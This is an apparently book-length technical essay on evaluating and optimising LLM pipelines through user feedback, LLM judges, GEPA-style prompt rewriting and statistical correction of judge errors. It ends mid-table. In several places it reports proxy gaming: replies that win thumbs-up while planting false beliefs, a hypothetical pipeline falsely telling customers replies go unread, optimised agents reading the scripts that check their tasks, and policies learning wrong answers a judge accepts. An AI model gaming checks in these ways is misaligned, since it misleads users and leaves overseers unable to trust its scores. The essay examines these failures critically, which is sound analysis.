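In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The model looked for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over their personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average.

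The researchers also looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's words, for instance by sending a partner a message it had written. Many of the users who had acted expressed regret. The ratings probably differ because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people with a false belief don't know that it is false. This evidence is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies. But it fits the booking experiment, where users gave good ratings because they couldn't see the error.

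Return visits have a similar weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab notes that such correlations don't establish a cause, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Even so, a company can't assume that a user who comes back every day is benefiting.

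The logs correctly record that users gave a thumbs-up, came back the next day or kept the edit, but not whether this was good for them. More data about the same events won't answer that question. An LLM judge has the same problem when it accurately applies a bad rubric.

Suppose the shop trains its pipeline to reduce the number of reopened tickets. The pipeline could learn to explain refunds more clearly, or to tell customers that nobody reads replies to this address. Both would lower the count, but only the first would help the customer who is waiting for £42.50. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards mixes events that serve the person affected with events that may not. A student's exam result or a patient's resting heart rate reflects that person's own interests fairly closely. Profit benefits the seller, and a like records only that somebody was pleased at the time. Before training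 on any of these, a developer needs to ask whether the person affected would still welcome the event if they knew how the pipeline had caused it.

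## What a verdict costs and how much it says

Even if a shop finds a real-world outcome that its customers would welcome, it may be unable to collect enough verdicts to learn from. Each verdict requires a customer and takes time to collect, and a reliable comparison can take tens of thousands of verdicts. Rule-based checks and LLM judges are much faster and don't require customers. They can also describe a fault in words, and a pipeline can learn more from a description than from a number.

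### The price of 10,000 verdicts

Many rule-based checks cost almost nothing, but checks that run code cost more if each test needs its own container (a sandbox that developers can rent). OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, lists the smallest container at $0.03 for 20 minutes, with a five-minute minimum. At that minimum, a separate container for each of 10,000 outputs would cost about $75, though developers can often run many tests in one container.

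The cost of an LLM judge depends on how much text it reads and writes. Suppose each verdict takes 1,500 tokens of input, covering the instructions, the refund policy and the reply, and the judge writes 300 tokens. Then 10,000 verdicts use 15 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the total is 15 × $2 + 3 × $10 = $60. A judge that reasons at length might write 2,000 tokens instead, and the developer pays for those too:

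| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 verdicts, 300 tokens written | 10,000 verdicts, 2,000 tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (discounted "Flex" rate) | $0.05 / $0.25 | $1.50 | $5.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $60 | $230 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $240 | $920 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $240 | $920 |

The last row uses the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and assumes that Claude splits the text into the same number of tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a Batch service that halves the cost. OpenAI also charges much less for input it has recently processed. If 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens are the same every time, this discount lowers the $60 to about $37. Running the judge three times triples the cost.

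A person who spent a minute on each of 10,000 replies would need about 167 hours. Most companies already log clicks and reopened tickets, so recording real-world outcomes costs very little, but they have to wait for the outcomes to occur.

### How many verdicts a decision takes

A program or an LLM judge can return a verdict in seconds or minutes, and developers who can wait longer often pay less. For some background requests, OpenAI takes 30% off for results within two hours and 40% off for results within eight. A real-world outcome arrives only when somebody acts, so faster computers don't shorten the shop's seven-day wait to see whether tickets are reopened.

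Suppose the shop wants to estimate the share of its replies that pass the judge, to within a margin m. The number of replies it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where p is the pass rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a shop that has no idea of its pass rate should use that value. For a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives about 1,070 replies, which GPT-6.2 Sol can judge for about $6.40. If the pass rate is near 90%, 384 replies are enough. The margin covers only the luck of which replies the shop sampled. A judge that misses a certain kind of mistake will miss it in a million replies too.

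For a comparison of two versions, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed for each version:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here p is the current rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power).

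An advertiser needs about 116,000 impressions (times that someone sees the ad) per version to detect a rise in click rate from 3.0% to 3.2%, which is about the size of AdLlama's improvement at Meta. The calculation is 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.002². With two versions per test, an advertiser with a million impressions a month can test about four ideas in that time. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many impressions, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The formula also treats impressions as independent, so an advertiser needs more if the same people see the ad repeatedly.

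The numbers are so large because changing the text usually has only a small effect on what people do. Suppose 5% of the shop's replies give the wrong number of days and a new prompt corrects them all. The judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 85%, and detecting that takes 1,024 replies per version. But if one in five of the misled customers would have written back because of the mistake, the reopening rate falls by one point, say from 18% to 17%. Detecting that takes about 23,600 customers per version. At 1,000 refunds a week, the reopening test would last 47 weeks, whereas the judge could finish the same day for about $12.

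A shop that relied on reopened tickets could therefore test only about one small improvement a year. It could test big changes faster, since detecting a fall from 18% to 13% takes only about 945 customers per version, or two weeks plus the seven-day wait. With the judge, it could compare a hundred new prompts with the old one for about $620. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three in a hundred useless prompts would look better than the old one by chance, but the shop can afford to retest the apparent winners on new replies.

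### Risk to the people exposed

A rule-based check that runs on the shop's own computer doesn't show the draft to customers or send their data elsewhere. An LLM judge doesn't show customers the draft either, but the shop may have to send customers' emails to another company, which may store them. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention by default for its Fable models, for safety monitoring. The shop can reduce the privacy risk by removing names and addresses before sending the emails.

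An outcome test tries the new reply on real customers, so a bad reply can harm them. If the new reply in the 47-week test were one point worse instead of better, about 236 extra people would write back before the test ended. A reply that told customers to send their card number by email could do serious harm on the first day. The shop can start with a small share of customers, but a small trial can miss a rare problem. If nothing goes wrong for the first 300 customers, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at about 3 divided by the number of people.

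### How much information a verdict carries

A user either clicks or doesn't, so the result gives the developer at most one bit of information on average. If only 3% of users click, the average is about 0.19 bits, because the developer could nearly always have guessed the result. A score from 1 to 5 gives at most 2.3 bits, and the developer can't tell from either a click or a score what to change.

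Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of someone judging a cake. The judge likes the chocolate and wants many more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to make many more cakes to discover that there were too few cherries.

A failed unit test can give the line of code where the program stopped, along with the expected and actual results. An LLM judge can point out that a refund reply promises the money in three days while the policy allows ten days. Outcomes sometimes come with an explanation too, since a customer who reopens a ticket usually writes why. But a unit test that returns only "fail" is no more informative than a click, so how much a developer learns depends on what the evaluator records as well as on its type.

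### How GEPA turns comments into a prompt

GRPO ignores any explanation that comes with a score, but GEPA, the program that rewrites prompts automatically, uses both. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The shop divides its past emails into a feedback set, which GEPA learns from, and a validation set, which it uses to choose between prompts. It scores the current prompts on the validation set.
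2. GEPA picks a version of the pipeline to improve. For each validation email, it finds the version with the highest score, and then chooses at random among these leaders, favouring those that lead on more emails. It leaves out any version that another one beats or equals throughout.
3. It runs that version on three emails from the feedback set. The evaluator returns a score and a comment for each reply.
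4. It selects one prompt in the pipeline, taking them in turn. A language model reads this prompt, the record of the three runs, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the same three emails again. If the average score hasn't risen, it discards the new prompt.
6. If the score has risen, GEPA tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

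The selection rule in step 2 keeps a prompt that handles angry customers well even if its average score is mediocre. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always improving the highest-scoring prompt. Over four tasks, their rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points and the simpler one by 6.1, partly because the simpler search could use up its budget on a prompt it couldn't improve.

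Three emails are a very small sample. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) note in *AdaGEPA* that a new prompt can fix the errors in those examples but leave other errors uncorrected, or make answers wrong that were right before. Their method replaces at most one of the three with an example that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. This raised average validation scores across six tasks with the same number of runs.

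### GEPA compared with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks using Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the pipeline on one example, including the score. GEPA had far fewer:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
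| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO. The differences on the two document tasks are large, and each was measured on 300 test examples. The differences on IFBench and LiveBench-Math are small enough to be due to chance. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 questions, which the researchers repeated five times.

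The study's best-known figure is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts. This figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its final prompt, although it kept searching until it had used 3,593. When all rollouts are counted, GEPA used about six times fewer on average, and most of those it used were for validation.

GRPO might have done better with a longer run. The paper notes that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The main GRPO runs also trained only a small set of added weights, though training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between GRPO and GEPA. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns more from a few thousand rollouts, but they don't show which method would do better with unlimited rollouts.

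The absolute gains may matter more to developers who can't change a model's weights. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, from 53.0 to 65.2 over the same six tasks. The runs cost $86 in total, or about $14 per task.

Programs produced much of the helpful written feedback in these experiments. On HotpotQA and HoVer, a program listed the documents the pipeline still had to find, and on IFBench it listed the instructions the answer had broken. Written feedback therefore doesn't always require an LLM judge, but these programs worked only because somebody had already recorded the right documents or written a check for each instruction.

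Unlike GRPO, GEPA receives comments as well as scores, and it edits prompts instead of weights. Its advantage over GRPO could come from either difference.

### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) separated the effect of the comments from that of the search. The method keeps one best text. A language model with fixed weights reads that text and all the comments so far, then writes a new version. The evaluator compares the two and returns a preference and a comment explaining it. The new version replaces the old one only if the evaluator prefers it, but the comment is kept either way.

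The most informative test involved designing molecules that might work as drugs, written as strings of letters and symbols. A simulation estimated how strongly each molecule would bind to a chosen protein, and another program estimated its drug-likeness, q, from 0 to 1. The score was

$$\text{score} = \text{binding} - 10\,(1 - q)$$

In an example from Stanford AI Lab, one molecule has a binding of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, which gives it a total score of about 5.0. Another binds better, at 7.1, but has a drug-likeness of only 0.714 and a total of 4.2. The second molecule's better binding doesn't show in the totals, but the written feedback includes the separate figures and other properties, such as that molecule's basic amine, a chemical group that helps it attach to the protein. A chemist could then suggest adding such a group to the first molecule.

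Lee and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins, then repeated it with parts of the feedback missing or wrong:

| What the language model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preferences and written comments | 9.91 |
| Preferences only | 8.17 |
| No feedback (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Preferences alone were hardly better than no feedback, so nearly all of the gain came from the comments. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for this task, averaged 8.90, and the best specialised method averaged 9.46. On three of the six proteins, Feedback Descent found a molecule that scored higher than all 260,155 molecules in a standard database. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than REINVENT on average. However, the simulation is a rule-based check, and nobody made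 the molecules to test whether they bind.

A search like this would be impractical with clicks as feedback. If each of the 1,000 steps needed 116,000 impressions, the search would take an advertiser with a million impressions a month nearly ten years.

Lee and colleagues also used their method to rewrite prompts for four of GEPA's tasks. The program compared two prompts by grouping the examples according to which prompt had answered correctly. A language model then suggested which kinds of input caused the differences, and a statistical test filtered out suggestions that the results didn't support. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 62.4, compared with 61.3 for GEPA and 51.1 for GRPO. The small gap between the method and GEPA suggests that GEPA's results don't depend on the details of its search. The scores for GEPA and GRPO came from the earlier paper, so the comparison doesn't independently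 confirm that GRPO is weaker.

In a third test, the method revised drawings using comments from an LLM judge. After five rounds, the judge nearly always preferred the new drawings, even to those from a model that had been given the judge's criteria in advance. But the same judge had written the comments, so the test doesn't show that people would like the new drawings more.

### When the comment is wrong

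A wrong comment can be worse than no comment. In the molecule experiment, shuffled comments led to lower scores than independent attempts did. Shuffling a quarter of the comments cut the score for one protein from 10.19 to 8.16, below the 8.63 the model reached with no feedback. Shuffling half of them gave a higher score, 8.75, so the results vary a lot from run to run.

With half the comments shuffled, the method still beat 99.9% of the database on only one protein, and by a narrow margin, according to Lee and colleagues' own figures. They write that it did so on two proteins, and they describe the decline as graceful.

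Suppose the shop's judge misreads the policy and comments that refunds take three days. A single wrong score among hundreds would probably have little effect, but a language model may copy the comment into the prompt, and every customer would then read the error. GEPA keeps a new prompt only if its score rises, so scores from a separate, accurate check would stop the error. If the same judge also supplies the score, the wrong prompt will score higher.

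Agrawal and colleagues showed how much harm a wrong score can do. They reversed the score GEPA uses, so that it searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The new prompt still had to describe the task correctly. GEPA added harmless-looking trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with a copy of the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

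### When the prompt memorises the examples

A comment can also be accurate but too specific to help with new cases. GEPA's instructions encourage such detail by telling the language model to put all the "niche and domain specific" facts about the task in the prompt, because the pipeline may not have them later. The shop's ten-day refund period belongs in the prompt, but a note about one customer's headphones doesn't.

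In July 2026, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested the danger in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They gave GEPA 200 rollouts to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks, then tested the agent on those 12 plus 10 new ones. After another 200 rollouts on all 22, they tested it again.

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. Much of the new text was lessons for specific tasks, identified by name. The lesson for setting up a web server included the likely location of the required file and an instruction to read the script that would check the agent's work.

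Each agent attempted every task twice. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 |

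Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted, meaning that it learned the details of its examples instead of general lessons. The prompt is good evidence of this, but the scores are weak evidence. Across the 22 tasks, GEPA's agent succeeded in only one fewer attempt than the original. On the ten new tasks alone, the counts imply that it succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the original in 10, a difference that could still be chance.

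The comparison between optimisers is weaker still. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, which developed the winning method, RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL could change the agent's tools and code, while GEPA could change only the prompt. A version of GEPA that could edit code produced nothing usable. RELAI-VCL sensibly rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, but its improvements also included searching for the scripts that check each task, which wouldn't come with a real user's request.

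Twelve tasks are also very few to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues had 150 training examples and 300 validation examples for three of their six tasks, and they measured the final scores on examples that GEPA had not used. The large gains on HotpotQA and HoVer therefore can't come from memorised answers. But GEPA gained least on IFBench, with both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini. IFBench is the only task whose test uses types of instruction that don't appear in training, so part of GEPA's advantage on the other tasks may come from facts that help only with similar examples.

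A developer can at least read a prompt, which is much harder to do with a model's weights. Anyone at the shop who found a paragraph in the prompt about one customer's headphones could delete it and test the prompt on the validation emails again.

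## How well cheap evaluators predict real results

The shop can afford to test a hundred prompts with an LLM judge, but this helps only if fewer customers write back when the shop uses the prompts that score best. The judge can pick the best prompt even if its pass rates are inaccurate, for example if it overrates every prompt's replies by ten points. But a manager deciding whether the replies are good enough to send needs to know the true pass rate.

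### Fixes that pass their tests

Passing the tests is enough in SWE-bench Verified, but in a real project a fix also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.)

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the collection's 500 problems, and either accepted each fix or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them which fixes came from AI.

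Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model would score 100% if maintainers accepted its fixes as often as the human ones.

As a hypothetical example, if a model's fixes pass the tests on 56% of problems and maintainers accept its fixes on 21%, the raw gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 31%, which narrows the gap to 25 points. METR's average gaps were similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

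The standard error of the 24.2 points is 2.7, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%. In the example, the gap would then be between 18 and 30 points, which is still large.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for instance too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Better tests might catch the first two kinds of error, but the tests were never meant to detect badly written code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its fixes didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the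 Claude models.

Models can rank differently depending on whether their work is scored by tests or by maintainers. For each of five models, METR estimated how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. GPT-5 ranked second based on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last based on the maintainers' judgments, at two minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first both times, but its estimate fell from 50 minutes to eight. These estimates are shaky because most of the problems take a similar amount of time, but they suggest that the tests' error varies by model.

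METR lists several reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. Each model had one attempt per problem, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after the review. Better instructions might correct much of the poor style. The maintainers judged old problems without the automatic checks they normally run, and they may have recognised the human fixes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but the trend was less than half as steep, and no longer statistically significant, when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

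The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, but they are better evidence than an outsider's grade because the same people make these decisions for real. They still aren't real-world outcomes, because no project used the code and nobody learned whether it would have caused problems a month later.

### Predicting users' reactions

Meta's reward model for Love reactions, from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, predicted a real event much more closely. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of past A/B tests.

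The reward model was less reliable on single replies. It would score a reply that had earned a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels many of these errors. With only ten versions, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99.

None of the ten versions had been trained to earn the reward model's approval. When the researchers did train on its scores, the average predicted score rose by 18% in the version with the lower weight on hearts and 33% in the other, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%. The predictions were a little high, but both were within the margin of error of the live results. (The comparison is rough, because hearts were far more common in the reward model's training data than in real conversations.)

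The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well after the chatbot had been trained to earn them. But hearts had become a worse measure of conversation quality, as the falling helpfulness scores and needless goodbyes showed. A correlation of 0.95 with a proxy doesn't show how well the proxy will track quality once a model is trained on it. The researchers also found that the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

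Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, meaning a new user was still active in the second week. When hearts made up a ten-point larger share of a user's first-day feedback measure, the odds of retention were 8% higher. Hearts may not cause retention, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

Predicting retention directly is much harder. The researchers warn that reward models struggle with signals that are long-term or don't depend on particular replies. Someone's decision to return next week may depend on dozens of replies and on whether they have anything to ask.

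### Whether a better score brings a better result

Other companies have found weaker links between offline scores and live results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline tests with live A/B tests of 20 candidate models for suggesting code edits. One offline test measured each model's ratio of accepted to rejected edits. A higher ratio should mean users dismiss fewer suggestions, so a perfect test would have a rank correlation of −1 with dismissals. The actual correlation was −0.71 in one group of candidates and −0.45 in another. The researchers concluded that their offline tests could suggest hypotheses about particular outcomes but couldn't reliably rank the models.

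*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall scores for proposed strategies and online A/B test results, and 0.74 for its scores on correctness alone. Meta's figure is higher, probably because its reward model was trained on the same kind of event it was predicting.

A judge's scores can also predict the results of individual outputs without predicting the effect of a change to the pipeline. Suppose customers with simple questions usually get high-scoring replies and rarely write back, while customers with complicated questions get low-scoring replies and often write back. The scores will then predict which customers write back. But a new prompt that makes every reply more polite might raise all the scores without stopping anyone from writing back.

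Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a team can skip an A/B test only if past changes in the offline score have predicted past changes in the live result. He looked for this link in 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of the media site's past tests. The link was weak, even though both the scores and the outcomes were precise. Under a rule for deciding whether to release, test or drop each change, all 183 needed an A/B test.

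LLM judges also can't measure some outcomes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that checks short explanations of why a video service recommends a title. Its verdicts agreed well with people's, but it could only check whether an explanation met the company's standard. To learn whether members benefited from having explanations at all, the company ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Sessions in which a member found something to watch rose by 0.3%.

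### More code, fewer extra releases

An accurate measurement can still predict the final result poorly if much of the work comes afterwards. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

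The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, the estimated levels of activity, compared with no AI tools, were:

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
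| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, is usually reported to have risen by 180% while releases rose by 30%, but only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for those agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

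Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, they also found that the number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them; the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

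Test scores can also be a poor guide to how much AI helps developers. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Newer models seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thinks its new data understates the gain because some developers kept tasks out of the study when they expected AI to help with them.

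### Inverting known error rates

If a judge's pass rate is wrong because the judge makes mistakes, a developer can correct it with a small sample of outputs that people have labelled. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. No formula, however, can forecast releases from a count of commits.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. As before, a is the judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate p will be a + (1 − a − b)θ. Solving for θ gives

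$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose human labels show that the shop's judge accepts 30% of wrong replies and rejects 10% of right ones, so a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. If the judge accepts 66% of all replies, the true share of right replies is (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%. Out of 100 replies, the judge would accept 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 66.

This judge overrates the replies when the true rate is below 75% and underrates them when it is above 75%. At 75%, its two kinds of error cancel out. If the true rate rises from 60% to 90%, the judge's rate rises only from 66% to 84%.

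The denominator is J, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. When J is small, the formula magnifies any error in the measured rates. At a J of 0.2, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimated true rate. If the shop's judge passed only 25% of the replies, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −8%, a sign that the assumed error rates no longer apply or that the sample was too small.

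### Adding the average error

The second correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction for a large unlabelled set and adjust it by the average error in a small labelled one:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all outputs} + (\text{average label} - \text{judge's average on the labelled outputs})$$

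Suppose an LLM judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, and its average over 10,000 replies is 0.72. On 200 other replies that people have also scored, the judge's average is 0.74 and the people's is 0.66. The judge scores these replies 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected average for the 10,000 replies is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. This method works for both scores and pass/fail results.

The labelled replies alone would have given an estimate of 0.66. The correction accounts for the fact that the judge scored these 200 replies slightly higher than usual. This helps only if the judge's scores tend to rise and fall with people's. If they don't, the correction adds noise and can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone.

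*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the adjustment by a number λ, which depends on how informative the predictions are:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average label} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on all outputs} - \text{judge's average on the labelled outputs})$$

With λ at 1, the example still gives 0.66 + (0.72 − 0.74) = 0.64. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays at 0.66, the average of the labels.

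Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived formulas for comparing the precision of these methods. For the judge that accepts 30% of wrong replies and rejects 10% of right ones, with a true pass rate of 60%, 200 randomly chosen labels and a very large number of judge verdicts, their formulas give these 95% margins of error:

| Method | Margin of error |
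|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Inverting the error rates | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±5.3 points |

A shop with this judge would do better to rely on human labels alone than to use the judge's error rates to correct its results. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. If a judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for the corrected results to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

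Very small samples cause problems for prediction-powered inference too. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) doesn't report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Developers should also avoid correcting a judge with the labels they used to write its prompt. If the shop edits the prompt until the judge agrees with those 200 labels, the judge's errors will look smaller on them than on other replies.

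### When the outputs have changed

Both corrections can fail if the outputs have changed since people labelled them, but they don't fail in the same circumstances. Suppose the shop measured its judge when 60% of the replies were right, and applies the old corrections to a new version of the pipeline:

| Situation | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Inverting the old error rates | Adding the old average error |
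|---|---|---|---|---|
| When people labelled the replies | 60% | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| More replies are right, and the judge's error rates are the same | 80% | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| No more replies are right, but the judge now accepts half of the wrong ones | 60% | 74% | 73% | 68% |

In the second row, inverting the error rates still works, because it doesn't depend on how many replies are right. Lee and colleagues prefer this method for that reason, despite its wider margin of error. Adding the old average error fails, because the judge overrated the old replies by six points but underrates the new ones by two.

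In the third row, both methods show an improvement that didn't happen. This can easily occur after training, because a policy may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, as the model in Zhou's self-play experiment did. The developer would then be using a correction from before training to confirm a gain that came from those wrong answers.

Even without such training, a judge may have different error rates for different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the judge's scores by inverting a single set of error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers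 but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one set of rates couldn't fit both.

With labels from each model's own answers, the λ version of prediction-powered inference correctly identified Gemma as the better model. But it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

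The inputs can change as well. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that recent results predicted near-future performance better than older ones. A shop that starts selling furniture will get questions about delivery slots and assembly, and labels collected when it sold only headphones may not show how well its judge handles the new questions.

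Both corrections also assume that the labels are correct. They estimate how the labellers would have judged all the outputs, which may not be much use when experts disagree as often as they did in *TASTE*. If the shop's labellers are too lenient, the corrected rate will be too high.

The safest approach is to label a fresh random sample of replies from each version the shop is seriously thinking of using. At a minute per reply, 200 labels take a little over three hours, which is feasible for two or three prompts but not for all hundred.

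## Combining the three in one pipeline

A shop that runs several evaluators on the same refund reply will sometimes get conflicting results, so it has to decide in advance which result to use. There are four common ways to combine evaluators. A gate rejects any reply that fails it, regardless of the reply's other scores. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results. A second opinion means calling another evaluator only where the first is unreliable. Recalibration means comparing a cheap evaluator's scores with fresh human labels or real-world outcomes and correcting the evaluator when they differ.

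### When style outweighs a mistake

Suppose the shop gives 40% of the marks for stating the refund policy correctly and 60% for style. One draft is curt but correctly states that refunds take ten working days, while another is charming but states that they take three.

| Draft | Policy correct | Style | Weighted sum | Gate (policy × style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
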